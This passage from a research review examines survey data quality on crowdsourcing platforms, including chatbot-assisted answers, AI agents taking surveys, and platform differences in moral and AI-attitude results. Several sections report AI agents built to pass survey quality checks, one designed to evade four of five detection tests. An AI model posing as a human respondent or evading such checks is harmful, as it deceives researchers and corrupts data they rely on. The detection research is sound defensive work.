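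Among the panel members, 89% would turn the trolley, compared with 78% of the Mechanical Turk workers. Leaving out workers who had seen the problem before raised the Mechanical Turk figure to about 86%, which removed most of the 11-point gap between the two platforms. Experienced workers may also have differed in other ways, but the link between prior exposure and weaker responses to the two versions remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, marital status and race.

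Other results hardly changed. Support for pushing the bystander was between 30% and 35% in all three groups, and far more people in each group supported turning the trolley. Prior exposure also had no detectable effect on the results of the experiment that described a disease policy by lives saved or lives lost. It did raise scores on a short test of trick questions, which is unsurprising because people can learn the answers.

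Workers' experience may affect economic games, in which people divide real money with strangers, more than it affects moral dilemmas. A newcomer might share half out of habit, while someone playing for the fiftieth time may have learned that keeping more pays better. Measured generosity on a platform could then fall as its workers gained experience, even if their values outside the game stayed the same.

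Reading about a wrongdoing repeatedly might make people judge it less harshly. Pillai and colleagues texted participants five headlines a day for 15 days, including invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated eight wrongdoings they had already read about and eight new ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100 (extremely unethical). The repeated wrongdoings averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines had found a drop about twice as large.

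Participants felt less angry about headlines they had seen before, and this reduced anger statistically accounted for much of the drop in ratings. Each further repetition had less effect than the last. In the fitted model, every doubling of the number of readings lowered the rating by about half a point, so going from 1 reading to 16 would lower it by about 2 points.

The study doesn't establish that experienced platform workers judge wrongdoing more leniently, because its participants read identical headlines repeatedly, whereas a worker who takes many moral surveys mostly reads different stories about different people. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to new descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they haven't tested this. Even if it extended to the nurse question, a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale would be small compared with many of the platform differences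 caused by careless answers.

Dataset builders can ask respondents whether they have seen an item before, but the answers may be unreliable. In the comparison that included the trolley problem, about 7% of panel members who passed the language test said they had seen a question about the height of Mount Everest before. Among those who failed, 22% said so, probably because many were answering yes without reading.

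## Answers written or chosen by AI tools

A survey worker can think through the question about the nurse or paste it into a chatbot and select whatever answer it gives, and is paid the same either way. The AI term of the accounting identity covers the effect of these AI-assisted responses and of responses from AI agents, which involve no person.

Published figures for AI use range from almost nothing to more than 80%, partly because researchers count different things. If 100 workers each complete 1,000 studies and use a chatbot in just one of them, all of the workers have used AI, but only 0.1% of their submissions involved it. Anyone using a dataset needs to know the share of submissions that involved AI, while surveys of workers usually report the share of workers who have used it.

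### What workers asked ChatGPT during studies

Many early estimates of AI use came from asking workers directly. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. Other researchers inferred AI use from a single task, sometimes one that lends itself to AI use, such as summarising scientific text.

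Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead looked at what people had typed into ChatGPT. They obtained the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and matched the two by time. Whenever a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a study, they used a language model to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any of what the study was meant to measure. They didn't count explaining the instructions or polishing an answer the worker had already given.

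The records cover 712,930 submissions by 408 workers between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help at least once, but only 7,100 submissions (1%) were made with its help. The share of workers is much higher than the share of submissions because each worker made about 1,750 submissions on average. Only 13.5% of workers had help on at least 2% of their submissions.

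The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the submissions that appear to have involved ChatGPT. They averaged about 217 such submissions each, while the rest averaged fewer than 7. Without those 21, the overall rate of such submissions would have been 0.4%. These workers seem to have used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their own submissions.

Participants in affected submissions typically used ChatGPT for only part of the survey. In 40% of these submissions they had only one exchange with it, and in the others the first and last messages typically spanned less than a third of the study. Therefore, probably less than 1% of individual answers came from ChatGPT.

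For datasets of values, the kind of answer affected matters more than the total number affected. In about 55% of affected submissions, ChatGPT helped with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. About 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 58% involved free text (some involved both). Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers covers only free text, so it would miss an annotator who asks ChatGPT which reply to the father is better and then clicks on that reply.

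Workers also faced little risk from the approval system. Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions and 99.7% of the others. In all 60 cases where the chat itself showed that the study had banned AI and the researcher had made a decision about payment, the researcher paid.

#### How far the 1% can be trusted

All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the Prolific workers Sehgal and colleagues surveyed separately. If the other 37% never used AI and took as many studies as the weekly users, the rate of AI-assisted submissions for the whole platform would be about 0.6%. But 76.5% of the 408 also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the team didn't collect those histories. If the other chatbots had helped with as many additional submissions as ChatGPT did, the rate among the 408 would be about 2%.

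The classifier could have made mistakes, since its judgments differed from a human coder's on 12 of 100 submissions. But it can't have missed much use of ChatGPT, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions.

A more serious worry is that people who use ChatGPT on every study have a good reason not to share their records. Of 767 people who had already donated their chats, 425 agreed months later to share their Prolific records. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who agreed, which is reassuring, but they may still have used it more on surveys. Since so few workers account for most of the problem, missing even a few would change the estimate. If the study had missed another 21 people like its top 21, the true rate would be about 1.5%.

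Asking workers whether they use AI seems to produce figures that are much too low. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some lists included a statement about having used AI on a study, so the difference in average counts gave an estimate of the share who had done so without revealing anyone's answer. That estimate, however, was 14%, which wasn't significantly higher than the 11% from asking directly.

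If weekly ChatGPT users in general resembled the 408, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the true figure would be about 43%. Hiding individual answers made so little difference that fear of admitting AI use probably isn't the main reason for the shortfall. People who have done hundreds of studies may forget that they once asked a chatbot a question. The 408 may also have completed more studies than most workers, which would have given them more chances to use AI.

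### The same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk

The 1% figure applies only to Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. All participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. The survey page recorded copying, pasting and typing, and the last question was whether the participant had used AI.

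Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied text from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

Only four people were flagged on Prolific, so the rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The survey also had several open-ended questions, which make using a chatbot more tempting than rating questions do. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but the 41 flagged Mechanical Turk workers may not have been 41 separate people. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants and none of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some Mechanical Turk workers were working together or using several accounts.

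Nobody knows for certain which answers came from AI, so estimates of AI use depend heavily on the rule for flagging them. Across the conditions that allowed pasting, about 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, often for innocent reasons. In a Prolific pilot reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Counting every such attempt as AI use would give an estimate several times as high as Xu and Malkin's 8%.

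#### Six differences in opinion

The flagged participants answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions differently from everyone else. They were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on the use of their data. These differences don't necessarily mean that chatbots' answers favor privacy less than people's do.

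However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Comparing flagged with unflagged participants is therefore almost the same as comparing the two platforms. Separating the effect of being flagged from the effect of the platform would require comparing flagged and unflagged people on the same platform, but only five flagged people came from Prolific and only eight unflagged people came from Mechanical Turk.

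Careless clicking may explain the differences between flagged participants and the others better than AI use does. Only 67% of flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so many flagged participants had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Flagged participants were also more likely to say they had flown a drone, as would be expected if they were answering yes to everything.

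Preventing people from pasting didn't solve the problem. When Xu and Malkin disabled it for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless written answers, such as "yes" when asked for an explanation. On Prolific, where they merely asked 50 people not to use AI, they flagged nobody. That is encouraging, but they had flagged only four people in the same survey without the request.

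### The dispute over AI agents

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete a survey and pass ordinary quality checks. Westwood called such agents a "potential existential threat" to online survey research, and argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that pollsters need to verify that real people are taking part.

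The experiment showed that agents can take surveys, but it didn't measure how many do. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this, and their results seem to conflict at first.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Prolific paid for the study, and Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the company, led it. Prolific's own detection tool flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

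Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to respondents on seven platforms, to several AI agents, and to 211 people who took it in person. They kept the five tests that many agents failed but few in-person participants did, and counted anyone who failed at least one of these as possibly AI.

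| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

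#### Why the figures differ

Much of the conflict probably arises because the tests detect different things. Prolific's tool detects signs that software is operating the survey, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer should pass. The same person could fail the typing test used by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, which flags unusually fast or regular typing, very few keystrokes and some kinds of pasting. On Mechanical Turk, that test alone accounted for 37 of the 41 percentage points. Since Xu and Malkin had found most workers there pasting in text a year earlier, many of the 41% may have been people using a chatbot. In that case, 41% and 16% could both be about right, because the higher figure would include AI-assisted responses as well as AI-agent responses.

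If failing any one test counts as a failure, each added test can flag more real people by mistake. On Prolific, the failure rate rose from 1.5% with one test to 6% with five. If every AI agent fails and 2.4% of real people do, as they did in person, a 6% failure rate means that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. Even that estimate may be too high, because people at home paste text and look up answers more freely than people sitting near a research assistant. With samples of this size, the difference between 6% on Prolific and 2.4% in person could also be due to chance.

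False alarms matter most where agents are rare. If 1% of a platform's respondents were agents and all of them failed the tests, about 3.4% of all respondents would fail, and seven in ten of those would be human.

Some tests are much worse than these. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, compared detection methods on 125 people from Prolific and on five AI agents that each took the survey 25 times. Visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agents and flagged 14% of the people. Another method used questions that an AI might be able to answer but a person shouldn't, and it flagged 31% of the people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used a question of the same general kind that fewer than 2% of people tested in person failed, so the wording of a single item can greatly change how many people are wrongly flagged.

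Unusual behaviour can cause false alarms too. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that odd response times in one of their Prolific datasets might have come from bots. Chetverikov compared the data with results from a similar offline task and argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that the suspicion was unfounded. The original team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence was insufficient, but kept their general warning and published videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

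A low figure could instead mean that a test misses agents. Prolific's tool caught all 125 agent runs in Gordon's comparison, but those runs came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built. The tool might still miss an agent that someone else designed to avoid detection.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked outside experts to build AI agents that could complete a survey without being detected. Their tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on them, built an agent that passed four of the five and didn't attempt the last. Running this agent cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money at that price. That deterrent weakens as AI gets cheaper, and it doesn't apply to someone willing to pay to sway a poll.

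#### Westwood's objections and the replies

Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the Prolific study. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, he objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't given independent researchers access to its tool. Prolific does have a financial stake, since its chief executive, Bradley (2026), cites the same study in *The AI agent debate in online research* to argue that a good respondent costs $8.26 on direct panels, the category Prolific belongs to, and $74.43 on marketplaces.

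Gordon replies that the flagged respondents didn't look like modern AI. They were inconsistent and understood little, while chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the flagged responses probably came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades. This explains the flagged responses well, but it doesn't answer Westwood's concern that the tool might have missed others.

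Prolific says it can't publish all its checks and thresholds because cheats would use them to avoid detection. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't verify how well the checks work. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company refunds researchers twice the cost of any response that its tool identifies as coming from an AI agent, and accepts no other evidence. Researchers therefore can't use the number of refunds to work out how many agents the tool missed.

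Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld the agent's code. They add that a later audit by Westwood and Frederick, which reported AI use on one platform, omitted its questionnaire and sampling details and apparently skipped routine quality controls. They also argue that completing one survey is far easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

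The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Westwood accepts that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common problem. In the same article, Leib Litman of CloudResearch says AI agents aren't yet the threat some papers describe, but could become one soon. Both prevalence studies also found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform and that Prolific had few agents, if any. Independent tests of Prolific's tool would do more to resolve the remaining disagreement than another survey that uses it.

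#### What the users of a finished dataset can check

Published datasets usually omit records of typing and mouse movements, so later users may have only the answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tests how well detectors work on survey answers. The detectors could recognise answers that AI had written in full and, less reliably, answers it had revised, but they did little better than chance when an AI agent had completed the survey.

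Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score for detecting agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, a detector shown one agent and one person would still rate the person as more likely to be the agent a quarter of the time. Dataset builders who want to exclude agents therefore need to record how respondents answer during data collection.

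Researchers often rely on weaker signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The commonest signs they mentioned were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. But Xu and Malkin's flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, so a minimum completion time would probably have missed most of them. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to answer the survey about AI use.)

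### What AI content does to recorded values

#### Similar answers

Chatbots make written answers longer and more alike. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, answers flagged for AI use had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. Flagged answers scored 0.54 with one another on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and the others scored 0.35. Flagged participants asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as the others. When the survey asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

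Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that AI-written text is also suspiciously nice. A moral dataset that collects reasons as well as verdicts could therefore make people seem milder than they are. Exposure to chatbots can have a similar effect on answers people write themselves, so removing every AI-assisted response wouldn't eliminate it. Rilla and colleagues call this influence "spillover" and cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared.

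The sameness of AI answers can make a dataset of yes-or-no verdicts look better. Suppose 82% of people call some act wrong, so two people chosen at random agree about 70% of the time. If 20% of respondents clicked at random, agreement would fall to 63%. If the same 20% used a chatbot that always called the act wrong, agreement would rise to 75%. A dataset builder who judged quality by agreement would reject the data with random clicks but accept the data with chatbot answers.

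*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* questions the old assumption that careful, coherent answers are good data. Chatbots usually give careful, coherent answers, so a platform can score higher on measures of response validity because its members use them.

#### A model's opinion counted as a person's

Using a chatbot to answer a two-option question pulls the results towards the chatbot's own answer, whereas careless clicking pulls them towards 50%. *Synthetic social data* (2025) warns that chatbot errors are systematic and so may create false confidence. Rilla and colleagues add that language models tend to reflect Western norms, which would make AI-assisted answers from Kenya look more like answers from Canada than unaided answers would.

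Imagine that 58% of Kenyans and 71% of Canadians really do think the nurse did wrong, and that a popular chatbot always says so. By the mixture formula used earlier for careless answers, the effect depends on how many of the Kenyan answers come from the chatbot:

| Share of Kenyan answers from the chatbot | Recorded Kenyan figure | Gap with Canada |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13 points |
| 1% | 58.4% | 12.6 points |
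| 20% | 66.4% | 4.6 points |
| 41% | 75.2% | Kenyans appear stricter by 4.2 points |

If 20% of the answers in both countries came from the chatbot, the gap would shrink to 10.4 points. AI assistance can hardly affect the comparison at the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed on Prolific, but it could reverse the result at the rates found on Mechanical Turk.

AI-written answers may shrink or exaggerate differences within a country, depending on what the AI knows about the respondent. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew Research Center that AI-generated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Pew gave the models profiles of people to imitate, so an agent with an invented profile might produce the same errors. If a worker pastes in only the question, the chatbot has no basis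 for answering differently for a young Muslim woman than for an old Catholic man, so real differences between groups would shrink.

#### Published estimates of the bias

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, cited by Sehgal and colleagues, reports a simulation in which AI assistance on 10% of responses reduced an experiment's effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. This 10% reduction is what would happen if the AI-assisted answers showed no effect. The paper also used typing records from 928 Prolific participants to look for AI use.

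In the other simulation, Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance on 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. A shift of that size would occur if people were about evenly divided and every AI-assisted response gave the same answer. If the rate were 1% and everything else stayed the same, a percentage would shift by about half a point, and the figure in the experiment would drop from 0.40 to just under 0.40. Both changes are smaller than the sampling error in most of the datasets discussed so far.

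Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person, with higher numbers meaning more ethical. After the team excluded everyone who had failed a detection test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

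They take this as a sign that AI responses had inflated the rating. But people who paste in chatbot answers probably think it's acceptable, so excluding them may have removed sincere opinions along with artificial ones. For this question, testing for AI use is close to testing for the opinion itself. A question about the nurse would have less of this problem, though people who use AI on surveys may be more relaxed about breaking rules in general.

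#### Judging models against their own answers

When developers use a preference dataset to evaluate models, AI-assisted answers can make the evaluation circular. Suppose model A picks the reply that people prefer 70% of the time, and model B does so 73% of the time. If 20% of the "human" choices in the test data came from model A because annotators had asked it, model A will match all of those, and its score will rise to 76%. If model B agrees with model A 70% of the time, its score will fall to about 72%. Model A would then score higher despite predicting people's preferences less accurately, and a company might train its next model to resemble model A.

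If model A made 1% of the choices, its score would rise only to 70.3% and model B would still win. But a preference dataset may depend on far fewer people than the 408 whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined. If 28 annotators supply most of the choices, as in HH, a single heavy user of AI could affect the results. HH predates ChatGPT, but PRISM and Community Alignment came later. An annotator who had to justify choices in writing for Community Alignment's auditors could have asked a chatbot to write the justification.

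Some AI involvement in preference data is also deliberate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset that people and language models labelled using the same guideline, except that the team removed the sentences about using language models from the models' version. Readers can allow for AI use more easily when it is disclosed, but researchers who notice undisclosed use don't always report it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen AI-generated answers. Of these, 57% had excluded some, 27% had kept some with a label, and 14% had kept them without any special treatment.

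## What happens when the same questions are put to different platforms

Differences in population and in the questions asked can both contribute to the 13-point gap. Asking the same questions on two platforms in the same country, during the same weeks, removes both, so any remaining gap, apart from chance, is a platform effect.

### One survey about AI on two American samples

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute ran its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey on two samples of American adults. It recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and partner panels, including Dynata and Disqo, and 1,510 through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The team weighted both samples to match the census. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that the two samples' answers still differed significantly on 82% of the items.

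| | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI (weighted) | 66% | 57% |
| Believe sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believe sentient AIs are possible | 35% | 41% |
| Average moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Average perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Have had a conversation with an AI | 29% | 64% |

The 82% figure measures how widespread the differences were, not how large. With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 percentage points on an evenly divided question is enough to be statistically significant. The team also combined related questions into six indices: how much of a mind people attribute to AIs, moral concern for AIs, the treatment of sentient AIs, caution about developing them, activism on their behalf, and perceived threat. Judging by the published test statistics, the gaps on these indices ranged from roughly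 0.14 to 0.45 standard deviations, with the largest on moral concern.

Gaps of this size can reverse an apparent trend. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, and to 66% in the 2024 Ipsos sample. If the team had switched to Prolific in 2024, support would have seemed to fall to 57%. A developer who collects new preference data every year and changes platform in between could likewise mistake a difference between platforms for a change in preferences.

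### Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts

The Sentience Institute tested whether the gap arose because the Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI. It used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study wage differences.

The method starts with a separate regression for each sample, which predicts people's answers from their measured traits. With a single trait *x*, the average answer in sample A is

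average answer in A = *a*ᴬ + *b*ᴬ × *x*ᴬ

where *x*ᴬ is the average level of the trait, *b*ᴬ is how much the answer changes with each unit of it, and *a*ᴬ is a constant. Sample B has its own version of the equation. If *b* is the average of the two slopes, then

gap between A and B = *b* × (*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) + remainder

The first term, the explained part, is the gap expected because one sample has more of the trait than the other. The rest of the gap arises because people with the same level of the trait answer differently in the two samples. With several traits, the analyst adds up the explained terms for each.

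The gap in moral concern is 2.94 − 2.51 = 0.43. The measured traits explain 4.3% of it, or about 0.02, leaving 0.41 unexplained. Weighting to the census left the gap at 0.43.

The total is low partly because some contributions cancel out. Prolific respondents read and watched more about AI than the Ipsos sample (1.90 versus 1.43 on exposure), and people with more exposure tended to show more moral concern. Exposure alone should therefore have put Prolific slightly ahead, so its contribution to the observed gap is negative, at −9.1%, or about −0.04. The six published contributions add up to −8.4%, so the other traits in the model must have contributed about +12.7% to reach the total of 4.3%.

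The total explained share can also be negative, as it was for four of the six indices. On the treatment of sentient AIs, the Ipsos sample scored 0.19 higher than the Prolific sample, and the explained share was −120.1%. Given their traits, Prolific respondents should have scored about 0.23 higher than the Ipsos sample. They scored 0.19 lower, so something outside the model must account for a difference of 0.42, or 220.1% of the gap. The percentages are this large mainly because the gap is small.

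The Sentience Institute concludes that it would be hard to reproduce the Ipsos results by adjusting Prolific data for demographics. The numbers support this, at least for the traits it measured. The decomposition doesn't show what makes up the unexplained part. It could include unmeasured traits, such as trust in technology companies, and differences in how carefully people answered. It could also include some of the effect of the measured traits, because respondents who misreport their age or education weaken the link between those traits and the answers, which makes the explained part look smaller.

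### Which sample to believe

The Sentience Institute calls the Ipsos sample "nationally representative" and treats it as the standard that Prolific fails to meet. But it is a quota sample from opt-in panels, not from KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's probability panel, so neither 66% nor 57% can be taken as the true level of support for a ban.

The Ipsos sample has better quotas, covering age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, whereas Prolific's standard representative sample balances only age, sex and ethnicity. About 10% of the Ipsos respondents hadn't finished high school, compared with under 1% on Prolific. But the team weighted each sample only on the traits it had been balanced for, so the comparison of 66% with 57% doesn't hold education or income constant.

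About 47% of the Ipsos sample and 6% of the Prolific sample reported incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census. This gap looks especially odd, and might exist because one group reported household income and the other personal income. If so, income's contribution to the decomposition would mean little.

A sample that matches the census on six traits may also still differ from the population in its moral concern for AI, just as quotas didn't make the opt-in samples accurate in Pew Research Center's 2021 comparison. A Prolific researcher has discussed the AIMS comparison and the possibility that different online samples have other biases nobody has measured. Prolific has an interest in raising that possibility, but such biases could affect both samples.

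#### Could yes-saying explain it?

The Ipsos respondents may also have answered less carefully. Dynata supplied some of them, and its members did much worse than Prolific's on Peer and colleagues' attention checks.

The AIMS results give some support to this explanation. The Ipsos sample scored higher on all six indices, including concern for AIs' welfare and fear of the threat they pose. People can sincerely hold both views, but respondents who agree with everything would also raise both scores. Random clicking fits less well because it would have pulled the averages toward the midpoint of the agreement scales, which appears to have been about 4. The Ipsos averages for caution (4.82) and threat (4.72) were further above that midpoint than Prolific's.

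Mercer's figure of 7% for yes-sayers comes from an opt-in survey that Pew Research Center (2026) ran on 14–19 November 2024, around the same time as AIMS. If 7% of the Ipsos sample agreed with everything and the rest answered just like the Prolific sample, the share who believe that sentient AIs already exist would rise from 11% to 17%, which is what the Ipsos sample showed. Support for a ban would rise only from 57% to 60%, which accounts for a third of the actual gap between the samples.

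Yes-saying could explain the whole gap on the ban only if about 21% of the Ipsos sample agreed with everything. At most 17% could have done so, because only 17% said that sentient AIs exist and only 19% said that they worked with AI. Ipsos respondents were also less likely than Prolific respondents to say that sentient AIs are possible, whereas yes-saying would have made them more likely.

Blanket yes-saying therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Some people may have a milder habit of choosing "somewhat agree" without saying yes to factual questions. The rest of the gap could be a real difference between the people who join Prolific and those who join the other panels.

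Filtering responses might not be enough. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an apparent effect that disappeared when researchers repeated the survey on a larger, higher-quality panel. They attributed the effect to inattentive and fraudulent answers from the first panel, and concluded that attention checks alone didn't fully solve the problem. Asking a probability panel the same AIMS questions would be more informative than cleaning either opt-in sample.

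### Fairness judgments pooled from two platforms

Some dataset builders recruit from two platforms and merge the results. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments about content moderation from 500 people on Mechanical Turk and 500 on Prolific. Each person saw 20 pairs of online comments that were nearly identical except for the group they mentioned. In one pair, one comment asked how many Muslims lived in someone's town and the other asked how many Lutherans did. Respondents said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, then guessed what the average American would say.

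Lerner and colleagues paid $2.40 on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which removes one common difference between the platforms. Mechanical Turk workers needed 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate to take part, while Prolific workers needed 1,000 tasks and a 97% approval rate. The team had to discard far more work on Mechanical Turk, where only 140 of the first 500 submissions were acceptable. A two-question screening test raised the acceptance rate to 65%, but the team dropped it because it slowed recruitment too much.

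The main text justifies merging the two sets of answers on the grounds that the platforms had very similar demographics and very similar levels of disagreement. The paper's own appendix calls the distributions of age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity "quite different":

| | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| Independent | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 54.6% | 66.6% |
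| LGBTQ+ | 20.6% | 14.8% |

#### What similar disagreement can hide

Lerner and colleagues measured disagreement with a coefficient of "unalikeability":

*u* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where each *p* is the share of people who chose a given answer. It is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool will differ, so it equals 0 when everyone agrees.

Suppose 70% of people on one platform say that deleting only one comment would be unfair, and 30% say so on the other. The disagreement, *u*, is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 on both platforms, even though the majorities are opposed. Very different values of *u* on the same pair of comments would mean that the platforms' answers differ, but similar values don't show that the answers are alike.

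Comparing the overall spread of *u* across 1,500 pairs is an even weaker test, because the pairs that divided people on Mechanical Turk may not be the ones that divided people on Prolific. Each platform also averaged fewer than seven judgments per pair, too few to measure *u* precisely for any single pair.

The paper's regressions give a rough estimate of how much the demographic differences matter. The odds of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for graduates, and 0.81 times as high for independents as for Democrats. Applied to the two samples, these and the other published ratios predict that Mechanical Turk's annotators would accept unequal treatment about 1.5 percentage points more often than Prolific's. The measured demographics therefore give little reason to object to the merger. But demographics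 explained little in the AIMS survey, so the real difference between the platforms could be much larger.

Lerner and colleagues made a more useful comparison when they tested the effect of a time limit. They had set a 12-minute timer on their first Mechanical Turk batch and later removed it. About 57% of the timed answers and 56% of the untimed ones called unequal treatment unfair. Leaving out the timed batch changed 62 majority verdicts across 1,500 pairs for personal opinions. Applying the same two checks to the two platforms would have given a much better basis for merging the data.

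### Why experiments travel better than averages

According to a Prolific case study, the Sentience Institute has used the platform for randomised experiments on how people view AIs with different degrees of sentience and autonomy. This is consistent with its warning about Prolific's averages, because an experiment randomly assigns people from one pool to two groups and compares them. Anything that shifts everyone's answers equally cancels out.

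The selection formula from earlier makes this precise. Let *d* be the effect of the treatment on one person, meaning the difference between that person's answers with and without it. Put *d* in the place of *y*, and the bias in the average effect is

Cov(*p*, *d*) / E(*p*)

where *p* is again the person's chance of taking part. If the treatment affects everyone equally, the covariance is zero, however unusual the sample. Suppose Prolific members rate their moral concern for AI 0.43 lower than panel members do, but reading a story about a sentient robot raises everyone's rating by 0.20. Both sources will show an effect of 0.20.

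Careless respondents usually weaken an effect. If 30% of people don't read the story in an experiment, and so show no effect, a true effect of 0.20 is measured as 0.14. It is therefore encouraging that two classic experiments produced the expected effect in all nine samples that Stagnaro and colleagues compared, though the size of an effect can still vary greatly between samples.

#### Eleven panels and two reversed effects

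In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson gave the same questionnaires to ten online panels and one group of students. Their first study had 6,438 participants. One of its experiments tested the default effect, in which people are more likely to agree to donate their organs if they count as donors unless they object. Another was the disease-policy framing experiment.

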